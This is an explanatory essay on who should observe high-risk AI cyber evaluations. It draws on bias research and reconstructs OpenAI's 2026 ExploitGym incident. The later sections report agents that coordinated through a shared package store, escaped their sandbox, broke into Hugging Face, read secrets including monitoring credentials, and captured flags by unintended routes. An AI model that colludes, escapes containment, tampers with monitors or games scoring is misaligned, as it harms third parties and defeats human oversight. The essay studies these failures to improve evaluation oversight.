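# Independent Oversight of High-Risk AI Capability Evaluations: Internal Observers, External Observers and Conflicts of Interest

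## Why dangerous-capability tests need someone to watch them

A high-risk capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer systems, and could itself cause harm if it went wrong. AI developers, government institutes and private contractors run these tests before a model's release. The results help them decide which protections the model needs.

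Many tests of a language model consist of questions and answers, and a bad answer has no effect outside the test. In a cyber test, the model works as an agent that runs commands on a computer, reads the output and tries again, sometimes for hours. If it can reach the internet, by mistake or by design, it can attack someone's real server. This happened in 2026 in tests involving OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and the question of who should watch these runs became urgent. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) concluded that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during pre-release testing itself.

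### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Released models have several layers of protection. Filters called classifiers run outside the model and block traffic that looks like an attack. Training also teaches the model itself to decline such requests. In a test with reduced safeguards, the tester has switched off or weakened these protections.

A filter that blocks dangerous requests also hides what the model can do. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 898 tasks, each of which requires a model to turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 solved none of the tasks. The filters stopped it before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it never got past initial exploration. With the filters off, it solved 120 tasks. Some protection remained even then, because the access programmes used in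 the study remove only the filters and a model can still refuse by itself. GPT-5.4, an older model, declined 36 tasks this way.

The unfiltered model matters even if the public only gets the filtered one, because filters fail. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how people can get around safeguards with trick prompts, retraining, or access to a copy of the model from before the safeguards were added. It argues for testing both with and without protections, since a model may look safe only because it is still weak, and its safeguards may not hold for a stronger successor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of testing a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals". That developer treats even the resulting score as a lower bound on what an attacker might get out of the model.

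### One test from start to finish

Cyber tests usually follow a capture-the-flag format. The tester hides a piece of data, the flag, in a target system, and the model has to retrieve it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes that this allows automatic scoring, because the model either submits the right flag or doesn't.

In one ExploitGym task, GPT-5.4 had to exploit a flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chromium-based browsers. It received the source code, the compiled program, a brief description and a five-line input that triggers the flaw, but not the patch, which would have revealed the cause. The agent worked in one container (a walled-off software environment), and the target ran in another, the only one that held the flag. This setup is a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model's actions away from other systems and the internet.

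On the release version of V8 the five lines produced only a harmless error. The agent worked out what drove the flaw and used it to read memory that should have been out of reach. It then tried to read the flag directly, failed, and kept building until it could run a program of its choice on the target. It sent the finished exploit across, got the flag back and saved it. (Wang and colleagues had turned off several standard defences for this task. With those on, GPT-5.4 no longer got through.)

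A captured flag counts only if the agent used the flaw it was supposed to use. A judge, itself an AI agent, decides this by reading the transcript of the run, which records the model's actions, the responses it received and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted, because it had found another way in for the other 90.

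The judge checks whether the score is valid, not whether the agent stayed within scope, meaning the targets and actions that the test permits. An agent that exploited the right flaw could still pass even if it also accessed a server belonging to someone outside the test. An observer, which can be a person, group or automated system, watches the run or reads its records afterwards to catch behaviour outside the permitted limits.

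GPT-5.5 averaged about 70 minutes and 375 model calls per task, or more than 1,000 hours and some 337,000 calls for one pass through the benchmark. Nobody reads all of that live, so in practice an automated monitor has to pick out a few runs and people have to decide what its alerts mean. A dispute about who should watch is therefore largely about who sets up the monitor and who responds to its alerts.

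### Four jobs

A test like this involves four jobs:

- Designing: choosing the tasks, building the sandbox and deciding what counts as success. The people who do this are the design team, and they know what result they expect.
- Operating: starting the runs, supplying the computing power, restarting what fails.
- Observing: looking for behaviour outside the scope.
- Deciding to stop. A person has stop authority if they have the recognised power to halt a run without the design team's consent.

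A single team of five engineers can easily write the tasks, launch them in the evening, skim the transcripts in the morning and decide among themselves whether an odd one warrants a halt. This is efficient, but they never have to convince an outsider that the odd run was fine.

Separating the people who run a test from those who check its results takes some effort, even where everyone intends it. University researchers designed ExploitGym and its method, while AI companies commented, arranged access and helped to run some experiments. Two AI judges, one built on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, scored most of the successful runs. When the researchers compared both judges with human verdicts on 58 transcripts, the Anthropic judge erred twice, each time by accepting an exploit of an unrelated bug, which is far too few errors to show favouritism. For two of Anthropic's models,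 however, Anthropic helped to produce the results and its own agent was the only judge.

Staff monitoring a test may also notice a possible problem and still let the test continue. OpenAI writes in its report on the July 2026 incident that on-call staff had investigated an earlier alert and advised that the run did not need to stop. The company now lets staff who receive alerts from its monitors end an experiment. It expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, which shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to continue.

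### Four kinds of independence

Software engineers have debated the use of separate checkers for decades, and their terms are useful here. NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, a page in the agency's software handbook, covers independent verification and validation, in which people other than the developers check that software meets its specification and does the right job. NASA and a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2005) both define independence by three parameters: technical, financial and managerial. For observers of AI tests, it helps to add a fourth, independence from the design team's information.

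- Independence from the design: the observer had no part in building the test. Example: an engineer from another project reads the transcripts.
- Independence from the money: the observer's budget and pay do not depend on the design team or on the result. Example: a public grant funds an evaluator whatever it reports.
- Independence from the chain of command: the observer chooses what to examine and answers to someone other than the design team's manager. Example: a security team reports to the head of security, who has no role in research.
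- Independence from the design team's information: the observer forms a view before hearing what the team expects. Example: a reader gets a stack of transcripts without knowing which ones the team considers normal.

Blinding means not telling an observer what is supposed to happen in a test. It guards against the expectation effect, in which this knowledge changes what even an honest observer sees or records. A conflict of interest is a stake, such as pay, career, future access or reputation, that gives an observer a reason to see or report less than there is. Blinding does little about that stake, and an observer whose funding poses no conflict can still be subject to the expectation effect.

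An observer can be independent in one way but not in others. A company's security team may have played no part in the test and may report to a different manager, but the same employer pays both it and the testers. An outside contractor is outside the developer's chain of command but may hope for another contract, and may learn everything it knows about the test from the people who built it. When a NASA supplier hires its own checker, the checker works for the supplier and NASA finds it harder to stay informed, so the agency created another team to monitor the arrangement. IEEE treats independence as a matter of degree and lists five common forms, one of which is internal to the developing organisation.

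### The argument for a separate observer

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Designers look for the result they built the test to find.
2. Designers want the run to finish.
3. Designers trust their own sandbox.
4. A separate observer shares these faults less.
5. So a separate observer will catch out-of-scope behaviour that the design team would overlook or explain away.

Engineers have long claimed that designers see what they are looking for. NASA writes that development teams "cannot be completely objective when reviewing their own work", and says the same of in-house checkers because they are still part of the team. According to IEEE, people with a "fresh viewpoint" find subtle errors that those too close to the solution miss. NASA cites the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, where problems surfaced well into operations even though its best engineers had worked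 on both. This evidence comes from experience, without a comparison group, and NASA credits new tools and methods as well as new perspectives.

The people running a test have a reason to want it to finish, because a halted run yields no score and someone is usually waiting for one. AISI wrote early on that independent evaluators often work under time pressure because a release is imminent, and Axios reported in July 2026 that the pace of development and the cost of computing were putting pressure on the people who test frontier models. This concern therefore applies to anyone who has to deliver the result, whoever employs them.

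Trust in the sandbox seems the most dangerous of the three faults. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a trade-press commentary, describes how security testers agree in advance on the targets, the systems to exclude and written conditions for stopping. This assumes that the test environment behaves as both parties think it does. A team that is sure its sandbox has no route to the internet will naturally assume that an attack on an unfamiliar server is part of the simulation.

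The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which is also its weakest. An outsider who works from the design team's documents also adopts the team's beliefs about the sandbox. The conclusion establishes less than people usually want, since an observer without the authority to stop a test may see every problem and be unable to act. Monitoring alone also cannot ensure containment, as a source familiar with the testing firm Irregular pointed out in Morris's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes*.

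### The case for the designers

In a cyber test, the model is supposed to attack, so the task may call for behaviour that would set off alarms on an office network, such as scanning for open ports or seizing administrator rights. When GPT-5.4 tried to read the flag directly, the design team would know at once whether it was cheating or taking an ordinary step, but someone who had never seen the task would struggle to tell.

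Designers should therefore aim to raise fewer false alarms. GPT-5.5's 90 unintended routes make up more than two-fifths of the flags it captured. An observer who halted every run that left the expected path would have lost all 90, and Wang and colleagues regard such departures as an important sign of capability. False alarms also tire staff, who may dismiss the next alert without checking it after chasing twenty of them. These are expectations, however, and measured false-alarm rates for each kind of observer would be better evidence.

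The UK institute's experience in July 2026 partly supports both sides. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team detected the problem through general monitoring, and the team running the evaluation then quickly worked out what the agent had done.

The designers also object that observers make secrecy harder to maintain. Transcripts of successful runs can contain working attacks, and tests in biology or chemistry produce material that is at least as sensitive. AISI divides its own staff into groups with named lists, limits access to those who need to know, and uses code names for companies and individual tests. Each observer adds another person to the list, which is a stronger objection to outsiders than to colleagues who already have clearance.

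### What insiders and outsiders are said to offer

A non-participating internal group consists of observers who work for the organisation that runs the test but had no part in designing it and do not depend on its result. The group already has access to the logs, can handle the dangerous material without a new contract, and can reach the right person at any hour. Its weakness is that a bad finding would embarrass the observers' own employer.

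An external body is an observer outside the organisation, such as a non-profit evaluator, a government institute or an auditor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI companies, says that outside assessors bring different methods, a fresh look at whether a developer's safety conclusions are sound, specialist knowledge and extra staff in busy periods. These benefits mostly concern competence and capacity.

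AISI put independence first in its early statement, written under its former name, the AI Safety Institute. It said outside evaluations would often have "legitimacy through their independence and absence of conflicts of interest", including in the choice of which risks to test. They would check companies' claims, complement the companies' own tests and keep governments informed. But the institute thought the science was too young for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe.

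It also said it needed developers to provide a "helpful only" version of the model, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and regular technical discussions with the staff who knew the model best. An outside body that relies on those discussions is independent of the developer's money and management, but still depends on the developer for some of its information. Without the discussions, it may not understand what it is seeing. Many outside evaluators have had little choice, since developers often give them limited access and little information or time.

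In its statement, AISI argues for having outsiders test models, which is a different job from watching someone else's test. An institute that writes its own tasks, builds its own sandbox and runs its own agents is a design team. It may want its run to finish even if it has no stake in the developer's success.

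## What experiments show about observers who know what to expect

The expectation effect can mislead even an observer who has no stake in a test. Psychologists, medical researchers and forensic scientists have measured it since the 1960s, mostly by giving observers different expectations about the same kind of material. They worked with rats, patients and fingerprints, so applying their results to AI transcripts requires extrapolation.

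### Students, rats and photographs

Rosenthal and Fode (1963), in *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat*, tested whether experimenters can unknowingly obtain the data they expect. Students trained 65 rats, in thirteen groups of five, in a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a choice between left and right. Half the students were told that their rats had been bred to be bright, and the other half that theirs had been bred to be dull. Neither story was true, but the "bright" rats learned better.

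*On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (Rosenthal, 1963) reports this result and that of a second rat study. The p-values were .01 and .02, so chance alone would rarely produce such differences, but p-values don't measure the size of a difference. Three experiments with people give a better idea of how large the effect can be. Thirty experimenters had a total of about 375 people rate photographs of neutral faces from −10 (extreme failure) to +10 (extreme success). All the experimenters read out the same instructions, but half expected an average rating of +5 and half expected −5. In each experiment, every experimenter who expected high ratings got a higher average than every experimenter who expected low ones.

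Incentives had a less predictable effect. Among 36 experimenters who worked for little or no money, expectation accounted for 18% of the variance in the results. Among 30 who had a stronger incentive to bias their results, or more explicit instructions to do so, the effect was weak and in the opposite direction, perhaps because they felt someone was bribing them. The students with the rats all wanted good learners so they could finish the exercise, yet those who expected dull rats still got poor learners. Rosenthal took this to suggest that expectation may be stronger than motivation. If he was right, much of the bias in an AI test would remain even after conflicts of interest were removed.

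Telling people about the effect may not remove it either. When Rosenthal revealed the deception, the students with "dull" rats admired how he had fooled the others but insisted that their own rat was "obviously really dull".

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one research programme, which used students as experimenters. Of the programme's twenty studies, Rosenthal could analyse twelve for the effect, and he found it to some degree in all twelve. He also mentions a 1962 thesis in which Ursula Ekren, using eight experimenters and 32 subjects, did not find the effect, though it was unclear whether her experimenters had taken in the expectations she tried to give them.

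Students in the rat studies handled the animals, and may have handled promising ones more patiently. Someone who reads a transcript the next morning can't change what the model did, so these studies apply mostly to the people who operate a test, who write the prompts and restart what fails. A smaller finding is more relevant to transcript readers. Recording errors were rare overall, but the more biased experimenters tended to make more and larger ones in favour of their hypothesis.

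### The same evidence, judged twice

The comparison is cleaner in medicine, because some clinical trials have two assessors judge the same patients, one who knows which treatment each patient received and one who doesn't. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients.

If the outcome is a wound that fails to heal, the odds ratio is the odds of failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the comparison group, so a lower ratio makes the treatment look better. For each trial, the researchers divided the odds ratio from assessors who knew the treatment by the odds ratio from blinded assessors. A result of 1 would mean no bias. The pooled result was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), meaning that assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect by 36% on average.

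The bias arose mainly because the unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than the blinded assessors, 984 against 1,335. The shortfall was 18% in the comparison groups and 35% in the treated groups, where they had most reason to hope for success. Yet the two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias from a trial. High agreement between a company's own reviewers and an outsider is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers are unbiased, unless the company also reports which way the disagreements went.

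The researchers scored how deeply each unblinded assessor was involved in the trial, as a proxy for how much they wanted the treatment to work, and found no significant link with the size of the bias (P=0.60). This somewhat weakens the case for separate observers, although with so few trials the researchers could easily have missed a moderate link. Still, the review gives firmer support for withholding information from observers than for replacing one group of observers with another.

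Results also varied widely between trials, with ratios from 0.02 to 14.4. Some trials showed a difference against the new treatment, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using 36% as a correction factor. Most outcomes required judgement, and the reviewers expected less bias for outcomes such as death. Their data pointed that way, with ratios of 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but the trend was not significant. Earlier comparisons of blinded trials with separate, unblinded trials found a smaller gap, a ratio of 0.91, and a study of ten large cardiovascular trials found that blinding the people who adjudicated outcomes made little difference. *Clinical trials with nonblinded outcome assessors have high observer bias* (Medical Xpress, 2013) reports that a later review by Hróbjartsson and others, covering 24 trials that used rating scales,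 again found a significant bias towards the treatment.

Those trials had different assessors judge the same patients. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) compared two judgments of the same evidence by the same observer. Five fingerprint examiners, with an average of 17 years' experience, agreed to be tested at some unannounced time in the following year. A colleague later gave each of them a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. The colleague said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in its investigation of the Madrid train bombing, but the examiners were told to ignore this and look only at the prints.

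Only one of the five experts stood by the earlier match. Three now declared a definite non-match, and one found too little information to decide. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

With a sample of five, the true share of examiners who would change their minds could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The story was also unusually strong, since it practically gave the examiners the answer. No comparison group judged its old cases again without a story. Dror and Rosenthal (2008), in *Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts*, put examiners' agreement with their own earlier conclusions at 89%. If each examiner had an 11% chance of changing a verdict without a story, the chance of four or more out of five doing so would be less than one in a thousand. So the story very probably did influence them,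 but the sample is too small to show by how much.

Milder contextual information has a smaller effect. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements when they heard that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. It also lists digital forensics, probably the field most similar to transcript reading, among those where researchers have found similar effects. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review by Cooper and Meterko of 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines, but describes the research as in its infancy. Another group of reviewers, writing in Open University's *CSI*, criticised the small samples, missing control groups and failure to measure whether the examiners were right.

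Context can also make people more careful. When fingerprint specialists checked conclusions they believed came from a famous colleague, they gave fewer definite answers and fewer wrong ones than a control group.

### Looking, reading and stopping

Expectations can mislead an observer at several points, and each needs a different remedy. For example, a model in a cyber test might connect to a server that is not on the list of permitted targets.

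Expectations can affect where observers look for evidence. An observer who believes the sandbox is sealed, for example, may never open the network log. *Justice at Risk?* describes crime-scene investigators who treated trace evidence at the same scene differently depending on whether they were told to expect a suicide or a violent death. Blinding does little for evidence that nobody collected, so a better remedy is to check a fixed list of logs after every run, plus a random sample of transcripts that nobody had reason to suspect.

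Another observer may open the log, see the address and take it for part of the simulation. The fingerprint studies illustrate this mechanism best, and it depends heavily on ambiguity. In earlier experiments with university students, Dror and colleagues found that emotional context influenced verdicts on unclear prints but had minimal effect on clear ones. Designers can therefore reduce the problem by making the evidence less ambiguous, for instance by giving observers a full list of simulated addresses, so that any other address counts as a breach.

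A third possibility is that the observer gets suspicious, finds one reassuring detail and closes the alert. The evidence on when people stop looking is less direct. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* gives the example of a fingerprint examiner who, after seeing photographs of mutilated victims, unconsciously demands less similarity before declaring a match. Rosenthal also tested how early results affect later ones by making the first two of an experimenter's six subjects accomplices, who gave either the expected answers or the opposite. Experimenters who first heard the expected answers then got data closer to their expectations from the other four subjects, who didn't know about the arrangement. Reading fifty clean transcripts may have a similar effect on how an observer reads the next one. A written rule on what staff must establish before they close an alert helps, and OpenAI's 30-minute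 limit is one version of it.

### How much one warning sign should change a mind

An observer who strongly expects the sandbox to hold can also reason correctly and still end up unconcerned. Suppose a sign, such as a reply from an unfamiliar server, is 50 times more likely if the sandbox leaks than if it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the observer should multiply the prior odds of a leak by 50, but odds that started very low can still be low afterward.

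- An engineer who put the chance of a leak at 0.1% starts with odds of 1 to 999. The sign raises them to 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%.
- A colleague who put it at 5% starts with odds of 1 to 19. The same sign raises them to 50 to 19, or about 72%.

They interpret the sign the same way and differ only in what they believed beforehand. The engineer may be right. If the team has attacked its own sandbox in every way it could think of and almost never got out, 0.1% may be a fair estimate, and most such signs will be false alarms. The engineer's certainty is misplaced if the 0.1% is based on everyone on the team saying the sandbox is sealed when nobody has checked.

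The engineer can recover from a bad starting point by continuing to look. A second sign of the same strength, if it is independent of the first, raises the 5% to about 71%, so stopping too early does a lot of damage to someone with a low prior. A 5% probability does not by itself justify carrying on without pausing, because the engineer should pause if an unnoticed leak would do more than about 21 times as much harm as a needless pause.

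### Two observers with the same blind spot

Dror and colleagues recount that a number of FBI and other experts verified the FBI's Madrid fingerprint match before an innocent man was arrested. Extra observers add little protection if they make the same mistakes.

Let each of two observers miss a share p of all violations, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Then the share that both miss is

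p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 20%, the results are:

| Relation between the two observers' errors | Violations that both miss |
|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 4% |
| Correlated (ρ = 0.5) | 12% |
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 20% |

In the middle case, the second observer misses 60% of the violations that the first one missed. A much weaker observer could be more useful if their misses were independent of the first observer's. Even if they missed 40% of all violations, the share missed by both observers would fall to 8%. This is the best argument for using an outsider who knows less about the test than the people who built it.

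The correlation often comes from shared information. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* cites experiments in which eyewitnesses often changed their lineup identification after hearing that the suspect had confessed, and alibi witnesses for an innocent suspect withdrew their support for the same reason. A court would count the confession and the testimony as separate evidence, even though the confession had influenced the testimony. Two AI observers from different organisations similarly lack independence if both rely on the design team's note that the sandbox has no route to the internet.

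### Hiding the expected answer

Blinding removes that note before the observer forms a view. Hróbjartsson and colleagues consider blinding possible in nearly all trials, and a small task compared with setting one up. For an AI test, it would mean giving the observer the transcripts and logs without the team's comments, predictions or labels for which runs were normal. The organisation could also mix in some transcripts with known violations, to keep observers alert and measure how many they miss. Without such a check, the 20% in the example above is a guess.

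Blinding seems to run straight into the designers' objection that someone who doesn't know the test can't tell a breach from an ordinary step.

Forensic scientists have a fairly precise answer to this objection. Bill Thompson's *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* uses a distinction from the US National Commission on Forensic Science. Information is relevant to the examiner's task if it changes how likely the evidence would be under one of the competing explanations, and irrelevant if it changes only how plausible an explanation seems before the evidence is examined. For example, it is relevant that a fingerprint came from a curved surface, because the curve distorts the print. According to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, which covers computer searches of fingerprint databases, examiners need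 to know the item, the position of the mark, the surface and the method that made the mark visible, but not the suspect's criminal history or alibi.

A similar list for an AI test could look like this:

- Give the observer the permitted targets and actions, the simulated addresses, the tools available to the model and the written conditions for stopping.
- Hold back the expected score, the team's confidence in its sandbox, its view of which oddities are harmless and the date on which someone needs the result.

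In the earlier example, knowing the scope helps the observer judge whether a sign really is 50 times more likely if there is a leak. The team's confidence affects only the prior, so the observer can know the full scope without knowing what the team expects to find.

The analogy is imperfect because a fingerprint examiner can report on the prints and leave the rest of the case to a court, while in an AI test someone has to decide within minutes whether to halt a run. That person needs a realistic prior, and if the team has tested the sandbox thoroughly, its confidence is evidence. Some forensic scientists argue more broadly that context makes decisions more accurate. It does when the context is right. Knowing about a DNA match made people's fingerprint comparisons more accurate when the prints matched and less accurate when they didn't. Thompson's model also shows that examiners who demand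 less similarity because of irrelevant information can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. For AI tests, the case where the context is wrong matters most, since a belief that the sandbox is sealed does the most harm when it is false.

Sequential unmasking is a milder form of blinding that keeps the useful context. The examiner studies the evidence alone and records a judgement, and only then receives the context, one piece at a time. A transcript reader could work like this:

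1. Read the logs and the transcript with the scope at hand.
2. Write down any possible breach, the reason for suspecting one and a level of confidence.
3. Read the design team's explanation.
4. Revise the judgement if the explanation warrants it, and keep both versions on file.

The team still gets to explain that a strange address belongs to the simulation, but the record shows that the observer had doubts and what removed them. If the only thing that removed them was the team's assurance, somebody can go and check it. The method costs time, so for a live alert it makes sense to pause the run at the second step and hear the explanation afterwards. (Clinical trials handle live decisions through separate monitoring committees.)

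Biasing context is sometimes part of the evidence and cannot be removed, so Dror's *Biased and Biasing* recommends blinding only "as much as possible". A transcript is an extreme case, since it includes the model's chain of thought. If the model writes that a server must be simulated, the observer reads that interpretation before the action it is supposed to explain. In Anthropic's tests at an outside partner, such a stated belief swayed even an AI monitor. Observers could reduce this influence by reading the commands and network logs first and recording a judgement before they read the model's reasoning.

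## OpenAI's cyber tests of May to July 2026: warnings seen inside the company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym escaped from their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs at least three times before that, the first in late May. The company's technical report of 26 August includes dates and times for most of these events but few details about who the observers were.

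The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI ran on its own network and that could fetch packages from the internet. Many separate runs logged in to it with the same credentials. According to OpenAI's reconstruction, agents first used Artifactory to exchange messages and then to get out of the sandbox.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | Who noticed at the time |
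|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving each other notes in Artifactory | No one, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team, at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights in Artifactory and scanned the research network | A security tool, then on-call staff |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Monitoring systems, then incident responders |
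| 8 July | Reached the internet again, within about a day of the cyber tests resuming | No one, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | A security tool, then incident responders |

OpenAI connected its agents with the breach on 20 July and announced this the next day.

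### Late May: a team sees the message board

Agents left the first notes during training runs, before any cyber test. One agent needed a protein database that it couldn't reach, guessed that another agent might have the file, and left a request in Artifactory. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May they had shared enough information to get online. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using this message board, as well as instances of disallowed internet access.

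OpenAI has published almost nothing else about this observation. It hasn't named the team or explained how the team noticed the activity, whom it told, or whether anyone on the team could have stopped the runs. The observers may have designed the training runs themselves, or may have been colleagues who came across it by chance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day as the report, adds only that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

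Both behaviours were easy to explain innocently. OpenAI lets agents cooperate in some runs, through an official tool. The agents wrote their notes with credentials that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. Some training runs were also allowed to use the internet through a controlled cache. Anyone reading a single transcript would have had to check that run's settings to know whether either behaviour was a breach. OpenAI now calls the internet access disallowed, but it's unclear whether the team recognised this in May.

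### 27 June: on-call staff let the test run

A month later, a security tool flagged a port sweep (a systematic search for open network connections) inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

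These responders probably had no part in designing the test, since they were brought in to investigate a security alert, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this. It also doesn't say whom they advised. The word "advised" suggests that someone else made the final decision, possibly the team running the evaluation. If so, the responders had no authority to stop the test.

Port sweeps are a normal part of a cyber test, so the test offered an innocent explanation for the alert. Once the responders had traced the alert to ExploitGym, they had answered the usual security question of whether an intruder had got in. But they still had to establish whether the agents were within scope. Artifactory was a company service that many other runs depended on, not a target. With a written list of permitted targets, the responders could have settled this in about a minute.

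OpenAI hasn't published the staff's reasons for not halting the tests, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* covers the decision but gives no motive either. The expectation effect may explain it, since the staff knew that a cyber test produces attacks and may have seen nothing unusual. They may instead have believed that the agents still couldn't reach the internet, thought that they lacked the authority to insist on a halt, or judged a halt too expensive. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Blinding the responders to the team's expectations might reduce the expectation effect, but it wouldn't help someone who sees the breach and has no power to act on it.

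The May observation would have helped here. A responder who knew that agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory should have started with a much higher probability of a leak, like the colleague in the earlier example who began at 5% instead of 0.1%. OpenAI doesn't say whether the on-call staff knew about the May observation.

### 5 July: a repair and a restart

The agents' traffic brought Artifactory down late on 4 July, and the next day OpenAI's monitoring systems raised another alert. This time the responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised storage areas and add-ons that could run commands, which together amounted to an administrator-level compromise. The responders took the service offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service overnight with the known vulnerabilities fixed. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July, and the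 cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

The office of US Representative Casar wrote to OpenAI that evaluations had continued after each of the three warnings. OpenAI's account implies that the cyber tests were down for about two days after the 5 July warning, but a broken service caused the interruption, and the tests restarted once it worked again. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart or whether anyone opposed it.

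There was a software flaw, so it was reasonable for the company to treat the event as one, but it gave less attention to what the agents' behaviour implied for the next run. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Yet on-call staff had found the message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May.

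Outside security practitioners were harsher. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams argues that the security team clearly knew agents were exploiting Artifactory and still failed to add monitoring that would catch the next exploit. He calls this negligence, which is a judgement about what a reasonable company would have done in July 2026, when there was little precedent. The factual part of his criticism seems sound, though. The measures OpenAI lists for 5 and 6 July block particular routes, and none adds monitoring. The agents were online again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

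The designers could have helped an observer decide which runs to read first, which security staff probably couldn't have done. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later checked its own results and found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Someone who knew both the warning and the scores could have told an observer to start with the runs on those tasks.

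OpenAI had also left out one of the original benchmark's safeguards, a check that the agent had used the intended flaw. Its grader therefore scored a stolen flag as highly as one obtained through that flaw. Many agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. But they had read about the original check online and spent days trying to satisfy it, including by attacking Hugging Face, though OpenAI's scoring didn't require it. Without the check, scoring also gave nobody a reason to look at how an agent had obtained its flag.

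### The victim notices first

OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought. By then it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. From 8 to 13 July, the agents being evaluated shared credentials and exploits and broke into Hugging Face, where they executed code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI has not reported that any of its staff noticed during those days.

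Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and began containing it before it knew where the agents came from. It disclosed the breach publicly on 16 July. The next day, while OpenAI's cyber tests were still running, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. The obvious interpretation for a customer was that it might be one of the victims.

The alert that finally ended the tests came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual activity in accounts connected with Artifactory, because agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A monitoring system is unreliable if the tested model can tamper with it,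 whether the company or an outside body runs it.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server while investigating.

This time the responders stopped the test. They had stronger evidence than on 27 June, and OpenAI's own systems were under attack, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the responders' authority had changed or who approved the halt. Shutting down every job involving that family of research models took longer. OpenAI believed it had done so by 23 July, but it then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July.

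### Noticing without stopping

The events of 27 June complicate the case for separate observers. If the responders were outside the design team, as seems likely, then separate observers saw the activity, traced it to the right test and found the message board, but still let the run continue.

Another observer might not have helped much, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. In the earlier example, two independent observers who each miss 20% of violations together notice 96%. If staff halt the run in only a quarter of the noticed cases, they stop 24% of violations. Replacing both observers with one who never misses anything would raise this to just 25%. With only one of the original observers, but a halt in half of the noticed cases, staff would stop 40%. When detection is already good and halts are rare, a better stopping rule helps far more than a better observer.

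Letting employees raise concerns with senior management may not be enough either. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models appropriately during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said no further security measures followed. The newspaper saw the messages. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

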